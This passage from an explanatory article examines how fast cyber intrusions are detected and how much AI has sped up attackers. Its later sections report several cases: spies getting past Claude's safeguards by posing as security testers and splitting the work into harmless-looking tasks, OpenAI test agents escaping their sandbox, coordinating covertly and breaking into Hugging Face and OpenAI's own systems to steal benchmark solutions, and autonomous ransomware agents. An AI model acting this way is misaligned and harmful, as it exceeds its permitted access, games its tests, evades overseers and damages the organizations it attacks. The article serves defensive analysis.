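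Monitoring, which Sophos sells, may not explain all of the difference between 11.5 days and one day. Companies that pay for it probably differ from those that don't in other ways, such as having security software on more of their machines. The combined median also depends on the share of Sophos's cases that come from monitoring customers, so it would fall if Sophos signed up more of them, even if nobody detected anything faster.

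Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recorded a median of 26.5 days before an intruder was detected in 2021. According to Black Hat Middle East and Africa, Unit 42's median fell from 13 days to seven in 2024. Mandiant's rose from 10 days to 11 in the same year. Both firms investigate serious intrusions at many kinds of organization, and their medians most likely moved in opposite directions because they have different clients with different attackers. A one-year change at a single firm is therefore weak evidence about defenders in general.

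### Why IBM's figure is so much longer

The most widely quoted figure outside incident response comes from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach 2026*. It puts the average breach at 247 days, up from 241 the year before, with 183 days to identify it and 64 to contain it. IBM's figure and Mandiant's 14 days measure different things, so they don't contradict each other.

The 64 days of containment come after detection, so they count as response time, which Mandiant's figure doesn't include. That leaves 183 days to compare with Mandiant's 14.

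IBM also reports a mean, and a few very long intrusions raise a mean far more than a median. In Mandiant's 2019 data, the median was 56 days, but 12% of intrusions lasted more than 700 days, which would bring the mean to at least 84 days even if all the others had ended at once. In the invented mix with 16% espionage, the median is 12.4 days and the mean is 40. If the same ratio held for Mandiant's real cases, a 14-day median would go with a mean of about 45 days.

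That is still only a quarter of 183, so most of the remaining gap must come from which cases each company counts and how it dates them. IBM's figures come from a survey of organizations that had a data breach, while Mandiant's investigators reconstruct each intrusion from the traces it left. An intrusion stopped before any data is at risk would not be a data breach, and Mandiant found data theft in only 40% of its 2025 cases. Mandiant's clients also include many companies that make an emergency call just after an attack becomes obvious.

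IBM's mean better shows how long a breach lasts from beginning to end, while Mandiant's median better shows how long a typical investigated intruder goes unnoticed. Neither measures a company's chance of stopping an attack. IBM also finds shorter times at firms that use AI for security, though those firms may differ from others in other ways too.

Even a reliable dwell time would be a poor measure of the harm done. SecurityWeek noted in its coverage of the 21-day median for 2021 that dwell time does not consistently correlate with the effect of a breach. For example, a thief who takes a customer database in an hour can do more damage than a spy who reads one person's email for a month.

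### Intrusions that nobody finds

Every figure so far covers only intrusions that somebody discovered. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that red teams from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gained domain-level control at two critical-infrastructure organizations, and that only one security operations center detected and contained the initial intrusion. If the testers had been real spies, dwell-time statistics could have included the short intrusion at that organization but would have missed the undetected one at the other.

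Published medians are too short because they leave out intrusions that are never found. If defenders find 60 of 100 intrusions, with a median dwell time of 10 days, and nobody ever finds the other 40, the true median for all 100 is about 26 days, assuming the dwell times of the 60 are exponentially distributed. If more than half are never found, the true median has no upper limit, but the published one can still be 10 days.

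Better detection can therefore make the published figure worse. If the defenders in this example also find 10 of the 40 hidden intrusions, each after several months, the published median rises from 10 days to almost 13, even though they are no slower to find the rest.

FireEye Mandiant thought something like this had happened in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, where the median rose from 106 days in 2016 to 177 in 2018. It suggested that companies had uncovered old compromises because they were paying more attention to security and to the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. In 2019 the median fell to 54 days.

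Some hidden intrusions are found by accident. Kutscher described in 2022 how an investigation into a criminal group that had installed cryptocurrency-mining software on its victims' systems led to two state-backed groups in the same networks. Without the mining software, those two intrusions would have stayed out of the figures for longer, perhaps for good.

A defender who uses AI to search a year of old logs would also add long cases to the record, by finding intrusions that had gone unnoticed for months. In the first years of such searches, the median dwell time could rise because defenders had improved.

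## How fast do attackers reach their goal, and how much of that speed comes from AI?

Dwell time depends on both the attacker and the defender, so it can't show how fast attackers have become. Several companies also time individual stages of an attack. The figures below come from Mandiant, CrowdStrike and Unit 42 (2026) and include averages, medians and shares.

| Stage | From | To | Latest figure |
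|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | release of the patch | first known attack | −7 days (mean, 2025) |
| Exploiting a flaw with public attack code | release of the code | attack | within 48 hours in 88% of cases (first half of 2026) |
| Hand-off to a second criminal group | initial access | second group has access | 22 seconds (median, 2025) |
| Breakout | initial access | first lateral movement | 29 minutes (average for criminals, 2025) |
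| Data theft | initial access | exfiltration | 72 minutes (fastest quarter of cases, October 2024 to September 2025) |

### Getting in

Many intrusions begin with a flaw in a program that anyone on the internet can reach. Mandiant measures the time to exploit, the number of days between the vendor's patch for a flaw and the first known attack that uses it. The average was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Kutscher now estimates it at minus 7 days, which means attacks began, on average, a week before a patch was available.

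A few long-running secret attacks can pull such an average below zero. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth flaw 115 days before it. The average is minus 7 days, yet a company that installs every patch within four days is safe from nine of the ten. Kutscher describes exploitation before the patch as routine, so the real mix is probably less extreme. How often it happens is unclear. CrowdStrike's announcement of the 2025 figures reports that attackers used 42% of vulnerabilities before public disclosure, while SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) gives 42% as the yearly rise in such attacks.

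Mandiant's average also covers only flaws that somebody exploited. Rapid7, another security company, reports that these made up 0.8% of the flaws disclosed in 2025, up from less than 0.1% in 2022. Rapid7 also tracks how long a flaw takes to enter CISA's catalogue of flaws known to be exploited. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5 and the mean from 61 days to 28.5, the same direction of change as in Mandiant's average.

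CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* measures how soon attackers exploit a flaw after someone publishes a proof of concept, which is working code that demonstrates an attack. Between January and June 2026, 88% of the exploitation CrowdStrike saw of such flaws came within 48 hours of the code's release. React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software, was also exploited quickly. According to SiliconANGLE, the flaw was disclosed and patches were released on December 3, 2025, working attack code appeared the next day, and two Chinese groups were attacking within 24 hours.

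Not all of this early activity is hostile. A researcher published code for a Linux flaw on April 29, 2026, and CrowdStrike saw people using it widely the next day. About 94% of the events in the first 24 hours were related to testing. The rest included activity by a Belarusian group, which CrowdStrike spotted a little over 20 hours after the disclosure. If the 88% includes tests like these, it overstates how many attackers are that fast.

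All of this happens before an intrusion begins. Faster exploitation lets attackers into more networks before the owners have patched, so the same analysts have more intrusions to handle, but it doesn't make each intrusion shorter.

### The 22-second hand-off

Kutscher reports that when one group breaks in and passes its access to another, the median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

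A 22-second hand-off is too fast for the first group to find a buyer and close a sale. Mandiant sees more groups working directly with a partner, and Kutscher says the first group increasingly installs the partner's preferred malware, or a hidden connection for it, during the original infection. A simple script can do that, and malware that installs other malware is much older than language models, so the hand-off could have become this fast without AI.

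The hand-off is more than 1,300 times faster, but the attack as a whole speeds up much less. The hypothetical intrusion at the manufacturer took 80 hours. If 8 of those hours had been spent waiting for the second group, removing the wait would have cut the total to 72, because the group would still have had to find the valuable files and delete the backups.

The change matters more for how defenders sort their alerts. When the hand-off took 8 hours, an analyst could often leave an alert about minor malware, picked up when an employee clicked a malicious advertisement, until the next morning. Kutscher now advises security teams to treat such alerts as a sign that a more serious intrusion is about to follow.

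### What the average breakout time leaves out

The average breakout time that CrowdStrike reports has fallen every year since 2022, according to figures collected in *How Faster Cyber-Attacks Are Reshaping Cybersecurity Strategy* (Palmer, 2026).

| Year | Average breakout time | Speed compared with the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 84 minutes | |
| 2023 | 62 minutes | 1.35 times as fast |
| 2024 | 48 minutes | 1.29 times as fast |
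| 2025 | 29 minutes | 1.66 times as fast |

CrowdStrike describes the latest change in breakout time as a 65% increase in speed, which is the same as a 40% drop in time. Palmer makes a common mistake in describing breakout time as the time between an attacker breaking in and leaving with the data. An attacker who has broken out may still be days away from stealing anything.

The average breakout time excludes intruders who never reach a second machine, so better defense can lower it. Suppose four intruders would break out after 10, 20, 60 and 102 minutes, an average of 48. If defenders start removing any intruder still on the first machine after 90 minutes, the slowest one drops out of the data and the average falls to 30. That nearly matches the change from 2024 to 2025, though no attacker in the example got faster. Better defense surely explains less than all of the real change, but the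 published average doesn't show how much.

CrowdStrike's announcement also omits the number of intrusions behind the average. The record of 27 seconds is even less informative, because a record can only fall, and it will tend to fall as a company watches more networks, whether or not the typical attacker changes.

CrowdStrike's August 2026 Threat Hunting Report counts automated attacks as well as interactive intrusions, in which a person types commands on the victim's systems. Earlier editions counted only interactive intrusions. Overall intrusion activity rose by roughly 4% in the 12 months to June 2026, after a 27% rise the year before. CrowdStrike attributes the slower growth to attackers putting their time into fewer, more complex campaigns. SiliconANGLE points out that the new total includes attacks that earlier totals left out. If CrowdStrike compared the new total with the old count,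 and automated attacks make up more than about 4% of the new total, then interactive intrusions fell.

The average breakout time comes from a different yearly report, but the same change, counting automated attacks, would make criminals look faster there. Adding 25 automated intrusions that break out in one minute to 100 interactive ones that average 29 minutes would lower the average to 23.4 minutes, even though no human attacker got faster. Automated attacks are still worth counting, because if AI agents take over work that people used to do at the keyboard, a count of interactive intrusions would miss the attacks that AI has sped up the most. Publishing separate averages for interactive and automated intrusions would solve the problem.

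### From entry to stolen data

Unit 42 found that the fastest 25% of intrusions went from initial access to exfiltration in 72 minutes, down from 285 minutes a year earlier. This drop is the basis for the claim that attacks are now four times faster. The 25% detail comes from the company's announcement, as relayed by KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026). The company's own blog post, Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), attributes the 72 minutes to "the fastest cases", which sounds like a record. The figure can't be a record, because Palo Alto Networks' *The Briefing Behind the 2026 Global IR Report* (2026) mentions thefts that took less than an hour.

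Most likely, the slowest intrusion in the fastest quarter took 72 minutes, and the other three quarters took longer. The sample covers more than 750 serious incidents in over 50 countries. It includes only cases in which the victim's security team had to call for help, so it leaves out attacks that a team stopped on its own.

Individual thefts can be much faster. CrowdStrike describes a 2025 intrusion in which the attackers began stealing data within four minutes of getting in. In another, a criminal group it calls Snarky Spider was stealing data less than five minutes after taking over an account.

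Snarky Spider starts with a phone call that steers an employee to a fake single sign-on page, which the employee opens on a personal phone. Single sign-on lets one login open many of a company's online applications, so an attacker who captures it can copy data directly from them. The attacker doesn't need a file server or lateral movement through the office network, so an intrusion like this has no breakout time. Monitoring software on the company's laptops would not record the login on the employee's phone. The five minutes start only once the attacker controls the account, so they exclude the phone call and the preparation for it.

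Stealing computing power can be faster still. In May 2026 an attacker took over an identity in a company's cloud, gave it administrator rights and unlocked access to the provider's AI models. The attacker then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the provider's limits slowed the requests.

Attackers who want to lock a whole network with ransomware usually need hours or days, while those who only want to copy data from a cloud application may need minutes. In a digest of its 2026 report, Microsoft (2026) gives the example of Storm-1175, a group that went from exploiting a web-facing flaw to running ransomware in as little as 24 hours. That is slower than the average of almost 17 hours that Huntress measured.

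### Days to minutes?

Microsoft makes the largest claim for AI. Its Digital Defense Report, published on October 1, 2026, covers July 2025 to June 2026. According to *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026), the report credits AI with cutting the time for exfiltration, password searches and lateral movement from days to minutes. The report's opening statement (Microsoft, 2026) applies "from days to minutes" to the whole security cycle and gives no measurement for it. Microsoft's web page for the report (*2026 Digital Defense Report*, 2026) gives the change as "from days to seconds" for parts of an attack.

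Other companies' figures don't fit a starting point of days. The average criminal needed 84 minutes to reach a second machine in 2022, before generative AI could have helped much. The fastest quarter of Unit 42's intrusions already reached exfiltration in 285 minutes a year before the latest figure. Slower attackers or whole campaigns may have taken days, but then the comparison is between a slow attack from the past and a fast one from the present.

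Microsoft's digest also reports that AI still orchestrates few attacks and that people still direct most complex intrusions, which is a reason to doubt that AI agents moved the averages. If one intrusion in 100 broke out in a minute because an agent ran it, an average of 29 minutes would fall by 17 seconds. AI could have changed the averages only by helping the many human attackers a little, which is harder to observe.

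CrowdStrike supports its claim with an 89% yearly increase in operations by "AI-enabled adversaries". That figure counts attacks by groups that use AI, but it doesn't show that those attacks were faster or that the groups would have attacked less without AI.

The average breakout time fell from 84 minutes in 2022 to 48 in 2024. Had it kept falling at the same percentage rate, it would have reached about 36 minutes in 2025, but it fell to 29. By this rough estimate, about 12 of the 19 minutes cut in 2025 continue the earlier trend, and about 7 go beyond it.

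Those 7 minutes don't measure AI's effect, because AI may have contributed to the earlier trend, especially in 2024, and other changes in 2025 may explain some or all of the extra speed. Three data points are also weak evidence of a trend. But the check does show that attackers were speeding up quickly when AI models were much less capable than they are now. CrowdStrike notes that the time to exploitation was already shrinking before frontier AI models, though it expects the models to shrink it further.

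Mandiant doubts that AI directly caused the breaches of 2025 because in its casework, Kutscher writes, the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and systemic failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by independent experts, also describes a causal link between AI and changes in attacks as hard to establish.

Staff at Unit 42 make more cautious claims than their employer's headline does. In Unit 42's *AI, Automation and Attacks* (2026), Andy Piazza, who directs its threat intelligence, says that the team has not seen a meaningful shift in capabilities from AI-enabled attacks, and that media coverage makes such campaigns look more common than they are. His colleague Richard Emerson puts more weight on AI and cites an extortion attack that an agent carried out from beginning to end with some human help. Piazza's view is somewhat more credible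 because it runs against his company's interest in selling defenses against AI attacks. He expects his assessment to change as more attackers adopt AI.

### Other reasons attacks got faster

The hand-off shows how much time criminals can save by reorganizing their work. Several other changes also shorten attacks by removing steps rather than by making the hacking faster.

Stolen logins are probably the most important factor. Adam Meyers, who heads CrowdStrike's work on adversaries, told Palmer that over the last 18 months criminals have been logging in rather than hacking in, and that very little stops someone who has logged in as a legitimate user. Unit 42 found that weaknesses in logins and permissions played a material role in nearly 90% of its investigations. An attacker with a valid account has less need to install malware or gain access to a more powerful account, both of which take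 time and can set off alerts.

Attackers also get such logins by phone. They got in through voice phishing in 11% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, while email phishing dropped to 6%. CrowdStrike saw voice phishing intrusions rise by 134% between 2024 and 2025, then double again in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months. The caller gets the employee to approve the login during the call, so the extra proof of identity that should stop someone from using a stolen password doesn't help.

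The same attackers often target cloud applications, where one login gives access to the data, and some have stopped encrypting victims' data. Palo Alto Networks reports that extortion with encryption declined by 15% as more attackers went straight to data theft, which is faster and harder to detect.

A change in the mix of attacks could explain even Unit 42's fourfold speed-up. Suppose there are two kinds of intrusion, a quick theft through a cloud login with a median of one hour and a slower attack on an office network with a median of two days, both with exponentially distributed times. If quick thefts make up 20% of cases, the fastest quarter of all intrusions finishes within about 285 minutes. If they make up 43%, the fastest quarter finishes within 72 minutes, even though neither kind of attack has become faster. The medians are invented and it would be a lot for the share of quick thefts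 to double within a year, so a changing mix probably explains only part of the speed-up. But the example shows that the time for the fastest quarter depends heavily on which kinds of attack are common.

These causes aren't fully separate from AI. In Microsoft's data, attackers got in through phishing in 23% of incidents, up from 7%, and through attacks on public-facing applications in 24%, up from 15%. According to Coker, Microsoft considers it likely that generative AI contributed to the growth in phishing and that AI tools for finding flaws contributed to the attacks on applications. But Mandiant's figures for email phishing fell while Microsoft's for phishing rose, and each company sees only its own customers. A fluent caller with a good story also doesn't need AI.

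### Where AI does save attackers time

There are well-documented cases of criminals and spies using AI after they break in. CrowdStrike reports that the criminal group Punk Spider used AI-generated scripts to extract passwords from memory and storage faster and to erase evidence. It also reports that the Russian group Fancy Bear used malware called LAMEHUG, which uses a language model to explore the victim's systems and collect documents. Kutscher describes QUIETVAULT, a program that steals passwords and keys. If the victim has AI command-line tools installed, QUIETVAULT gives those tools ready-made prompts to search for configuration files.

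Each of these saves time that a person would have spent writing a command or looking through folders, but how much depends on the attacker. A skilled ransomware crew already has scripts for such tasks and may gain a few minutes, while a beginner might otherwise have spent a day on them or given up. AI could therefore lower the average time by speeding up slow attackers, even if the fastest ones change little. It could also raise the average if beginners who would never have got past the first machine now do so slowly.

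Tests suggest that AI could save attackers more time than it has so far. SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate* (2026) reports that exfiltration took less than 72 minutes in some simulated AI-assisted attacks. Simulations show how fast AI can work when it is set up well, and criminals may take longer to reach that speed.

None of the averages above separates intrusions that used AI from those that didn't. The best evidence would compare the two among similar groups in the same months. Based on the available evidence, AI probably accounts for less than half of the speed attackers gained up to 2025, and stolen logins, closer cooperation between criminal groups and the move to cloud data account for more. This estimate is weaker for 2026 because most of the timing figures describe intrusions from 2025 or earlier. Unit 42's sample ends in September 2025, and the first ransomware attack run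 by an AI agent came to light only in July 2026.

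## What happened when AI agents attacked real networks?

Individual cases are the best evidence of how AI agents affect the race between attackers and defenders, because the published averages can't isolate AI's effect. Four well-known cases became public between November 2025 and September 2026. Only the Hugging Face intrusion has a detailed public record of both the attackers' and the defenders' timing.

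### Thirty targets at once

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that spies had used Claude against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and is highly confident that the Chinese state sponsors it. The spies got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks and telling the model that it was testing defenses for a security firm.

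Claude explored the targets' networks, found flaws, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. People picked the targets and approved the main steps. The reported four to six human decisions per campaign would total 120 to 180 if each target counted as a campaign, which a small team could manage. At its busiest, the operation sent thousands of requests, often several per second.

The spies got into only a small number of the 30 organizations. Claude also reported logins that didn't work and presented public information as secret, which slowed the spies down because somebody had to check its results.

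Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025, because the attack ran through its own service. Over the next ten days, it worked out the extent of the operation, closed accounts and warned the affected organizations. It did not publish when each break-in began or whether any victim had noticed, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the attackers went undetected.

The warning came from a new kind of outsider, the company whose model the attackers were using. Such a company can see an attack across 30 victims, while each victim sees only its own part. But it can't see the attack if the attackers use an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and run it on their own computers.

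### JadePuffer and the person behind it

Sysdig, which sells cloud security software, announced in July 2026 that it had documented the first completely autonomous ransomware attack in the real world. It named the agent and its method JadePuffer. Fortune (2026) reported that within weeks Sysdig found a new version aimed at trained AI models on company networks. These models are expensive to train, and their owners may not have a backup.

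A person chose the victim and supplied the logins, which is the objection to calling the attack "completely autonomous." Both steps came before initial access, so they don't affect the race with the defender. If the agent did everything from the first login to the ransom note, no human decision slowed the attack during that race.

The objection matters more for judging the agent's skill than its speed. Getting a working login is often the decisive step, and an agent that starts with a login has not shown that it can get one. But human ransomware crews also often buy their logins, so it is fair to compare their speed with JadePuffer's from the first login onward.

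Targeting AI models could make attacks shorter. The invented attacker at the manufacturer spent three days looking for valuable files and deleting backups. An agent told to encrypt one AI model that has no backup could skip most of that work. The time saved would depend on how well the owner protects the model.

### A hacking test that reached Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into it during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's technical report on the incident names two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model trained to be very persistent. The research model did most of the hacking. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from helping with attacks, to measure their maximum hacking ability.

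The test, called ExploitGym, requires an agent to write working attack code for a known flaw. Of its 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model OpenAI has tested, and the test's creators suspect that some of these are impossible. OpenAI found that the agents used forbidden methods more often on harder tasks and when they had longer to work.

The agents ran in closed environments and were not supposed to reach the internet or communicate with each other, but they did both. They left notes for one another in a shared store of software packages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198 that no model had solved. Three researchers from the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research independently investigated the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) calls the notes an "unsanctioned message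 board". InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents cooperated.

The agents inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions to their tasks. No person directed the individual steps of the intrusion, which Hugging Face's engineers reconstructed in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The engineers believe the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the solutions, according to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

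### How fast the agents moved

Most of the times below come from OpenAI's report. The times for the administrator rights and the last action come from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian technology company noze. A cluster is a group of machines that software manages as one system.

| Time (UTC, July 2026) | Event | Time since first entry |
|---|---|---|
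| Wed 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet from OpenAI's test environment | |
| Fri 10, 09:41 | Agents find 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset | |
| Sat 11, 04:38 | Agents read internal data from a Hugging Face server | 0 |
| Sat 11, 16:07 | Agents run their own commands on a server | 11 h 29 min |
| Sat 11, 17:58 | Agents control several servers | 13 h 20 min |
| Sat 11, 22:43 | Agents have administrator rights in several clusters | 18 h 5 min |
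| Sun 12, 17:28 | A 731 MB private file of test material reaches OpenAI's environment | 36 h 50 min |
| Mon 13, 00:50 | Agents copy Hugging Face's source code | 44 h 12 min |
| Mon 13, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts the agents' network access | 57 h 36 min |
| Sun 19, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert about its own systems | 8 days 7 h |

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. OpenAI reports that they went from running code in one place to controlling several clusters in under 13 hours. They had gained administrator rights around midnight, six and a half hours after the first command by noze's timing and nearly eight by OpenAI's. A single stolen credential was enough, because Hugging Face had mistakenly given it full rights in several clusters.

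The agents were slow by the usual measure of breakout time. They took 1 hour 51 minutes from their first command to reach other servers, or more than 13 hours from their first look at internal data, while the average criminal in CrowdStrike's data takes 29 minutes. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because many criminals start with a stolen employee login, while the agents had to find their own way into a production system.

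The agents' goal was also unusual. *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, which Hatagale wrote for the security company SecureLayer7, reports that they ran every destructive cloud command as a trial that changed nothing. A criminal with the same permissions could have started destroying or encrypting data about 18 hours after the first entry, close to the average of almost 17 hours that Huntress measured for ransomware groups.

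The amount of activity was much less ordinary. Hugging Face's animated replay of the attack contains 17,613 recovered actions, which noze breaks down by day:

- Thursday, July 9: 3,779
- Friday, July 10: 1,135
- Saturday, July 11: 7,677
- Sunday, July 12: 3,892
- Monday, July 13: 1,130

More than a quarter of the actions came on Thursday and Friday, before the agents got into Hugging Face. On Saturday the agents averaged more than five actions a minute. Most actions led nowhere, and Hatagale counts only 56 that moved data out. To save time, a person would probably have skipped most of the ideas that failed, but an agent can test them all with little effort. OpenAI describes how the agents shared credentials on their message board, so many could use what one had found.

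skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face's engineers as concluding that the flaws were familiar ones a capable human could have found. The agents differed from a human attacker in how many paths they could try and how quickly they replaced the ones that failed.

### Alerts over a weekend

The agents first got in at 04:38 UTC on a Saturday and took their last action on Monday afternoon. Several of Hugging Face's security tools reacted while the agents were inside, but no alert paged the on-call staff.

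Accounts differ on what went wrong. noze reports that nothing connected the separate alerts and that their priority stayed too low. Hatagale reports that Hugging Face's AI security software did connect them, but failed to raise their priority and page anyone. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) supports Hatagale, at least about how the company finally caught the intrusion. It reports that a language model sorted the signals from the security tools, and that the correlation between them revealed the compromise.

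The detection time kept increasing in either case, but the remedy depends on which of them is right. If no software had connected the alerts, better AI might have shortened the detection time. If software had already connected them, the company needed a rule about whom to wake.

In its disclosure on Thursday, July 16, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", without giving an exact time. If that means Monday, detection took between 43 and 58 hours, and the response took at most 14 hours 14 minutes.

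These figures allow a rough estimate of how much difference it made that nobody was paged. Suppose an alert had woken somebody at 16:07 on Saturday, when the agents ran their first command, and the response had taken the full 14 hours 14 minutes. Hugging Face would have shut the agents out by 06:21 on Sunday. The 731 MB file didn't reach OpenAI's environment until 11 hours after that time, and the source code didn't leave until more than 18 hours after it. The agents would still have got administrator rights, some credentials and possibly a smaller archive of test material that they took early on Sunday.

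In the actual attack, the agents had the large file in less than 37 hours, while detection and response together took 57 hours 36 minutes. Faster escalation, which doesn't require AI, would probably have changed that result. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day.

The agents took about 12,700 actions from Saturday to Monday, and this volume both helped and hurt the defenders. If each action had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of setting off an alert, the chance of at least one alert would have been 72%. But so many weak signals also make it hard to see which one matters. According to SANS, an organization that trains security staff, the early scouting appeared as low-confidence probes, each below the threshold for escalation.

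SANS recommends planting fake credentials and fake systems, because agents can't easily tell them from real ones. An agent that tries everything is likely to touch a decoy, while an employee has no reason to. So a single decoy alert would justify phoning someone at night, even if hundreds of other alerts did not.

### The investigation and the models that refused

Hugging Face also had to work out what the agents had done. It had retrieved some of their logs from an outside server the agents had used as a base. The logs held more than 17,000 events, and SANS describes them as full of the agents' monologues and of test code that looked like malicious software. Much of the remaining material was encrypted.

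Hugging Face had language models read the whole log, rebuild the timeline and list the credentials the agents had touched. The company reports that this took hours instead of the usual days. No team did the same analysis by hand, so the comparison rests on the company's experience. The saving is plausible, since a person reading one event every ten seconds would need 47 hours to read 17,000 events.

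Fast analysis of the logs saved days, but it did not shorten the agents' two and a half days inside. Hugging Face retrieved the logs while it was already forcing the agents out. The speed was still useful because stolen credentials stay dangerous until someone cancels them, and the company had to know which ones to cancel. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Investigators found the rest once they could decrypt the agents' messages.

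Hugging Face first sent the logs to leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked much of the work. The requests were full of attack commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. According to Hatagale and noze, the models were Claude Opus and Fable, both made by Anthropic. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it ran on its own computers.

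Hugging Face's disclosure does not say how long the refusals delayed the investigation, but the safeguards clearly hindered the defender more than the attackers. Hugging Face faced the full restrictions while investigating a real attack, whereas GTG-1002's spies got help from Claude by pretending to be security testers, and OpenAI had turned off its models' safeguards for the test.

The company advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack. It didn't conclude that commercial models should drop their safeguards. Running a model locally also keeps the attackers' data, and any passwords in it, from going to another company. Small firms would find this harder, because large models need expensive hardware. Providers could also approve incident-response teams in advance so the filters let their work through.

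### What OpenAI noticed, and when

OpenAI had signs of trouble long before it connected its agents with Hugging Face. On Saturday, June 27, its monitoring flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package store to post messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

A week later the agents' heavy traffic crashed the store. On July 5, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took the store offline, blocked the routes they knew about and put up a rebuilt version. The hacking tests resumed on July 7. By 12:06 a.m. on July 8, agents had reached the internet again.

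OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the importance of the message board at the time. In both cases an alert worked and people investigated, but they treated the problem as a fault in one test or one piece of software. Faster detection would not have prevented that mistake.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents only after a new alert on July 19. Investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on July 20 Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. By then, a warning from OpenAI could not have stopped the intrusion, which had ended six days before the alert.

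The alert on July 19 concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems, and it shows how much can happen between an alert and a response:

- 12:03 UTC: the monitoring tool raises the alert
- 14:43: agents have stolen access tokens and use cloud credentials to read 956 stored secrets
- 15:59: agents break out of their container and take control of the underlying machine
- 16:48: an agent creates an administrator account
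- 17:37: responders begin stopping the test runs

The delay of 5 hours 34 minutes is short compared with detection times at most companies, but the agents still made most of that afternoon's gains after the alert.

OpenAI now uses AI to monitor the reasoning that its models write down while they work, and aims to notify staff of an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity. On July 19, this would have meant a pause by 13:03, an hour after the alert and well before the agents read the secrets. The important part of the rule is that staff should pause when they are unsure. Uncertainty had let the test continue on June 27.

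OpenAI also says that this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company made that judgment after it knew what to look for, so the real margin might have been smaller. Only the organization running the model can use this method. A company attacked by a criminal's agents can see what they do on its network but can't read their reasoning.

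### Ten hours instead of two weeks

In September 2026 Unit 42 reported on a ransomware attack in which a person set the goals and made the important decisions while AI agents did the work. According to Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, the agents mapped the victim's systems, found passwords in its stored code and took control of its central store of credentials. They then used the victim's own AI services to continue the attack. All of this took less than 10 hours, and Unit 42 estimates that human teams would have needed around two weeks.

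The size of that speed-up depends on how the two weeks are counted. If human teams work around the clock in shifts, two weeks is 336 hours, and the agents were about 34 times faster. If it means ten eight-hour workdays, it is 80 hours, and the agents were about eight times faster. Unit 42 compares the attack to the work of several red teams but doesn't explain how it arrived at the two-week estimate. Mandiant's red teams needed only five to seven days, though the tasks surely differed.

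Criminals don't have to document every flaw or avoid disturbing a client's business, so red teams are also the wrong comparison for them. Ten hours is faster than Huntress' average for ransomware, but in Unit 42's other cases the fastest quarter of intruders had stolen data within 72 minutes. The agents' achievement was how much they did in ten hours. They used more than 50 known attack techniques and, at the attacker's request, left the victim an 80-page report on its security flaws.

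The attacker told Unit 42 during the ransom negotiations that AI had done the work, but an extortionist may exaggerate to frighten the victim into paying. Unit 42 also found supporting evidence, including notes that agents had passed to each other and scripts that it is highly confident AI wrote. Unit 42 sells defenses against AI attacks, so it also gains from a dramatic case, but this evidence makes AI's involvement likely.

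Unit 42 doesn't report when the victim noticed the intrusion, so it's unclear whether a quicker defender would have stopped it or whether the victim learned of it only from the ransom demand.

One control did stop the agents. When they tried to plant backdoors by changing the victim's infrastructure code, rules against unapproved changes blocked them. These rules don't depend on detecting or responding to an attack, so they work equally well whether an attacker takes ten minutes or ten days. Hatagale reports a similar result at Hugging Face, where the agents failed wherever permission was denied by default.

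The agents also made the cleanup harder, so AI can slow the defenders' response as well as speed up the attack. Unit 42 found that the agents had set up overlapping ways to keep their access, through login keys, cloud accounts and automated software builds. According to noze, they had a self-restarting foothold on eleven machines at Hugging Face. If defenders close such routes one at a time, the agents can use the remaining ones to reopen the others. Unit 42 therefore recommends closing them all at once, which needs preparation and probably automation.

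### Which attacks become known

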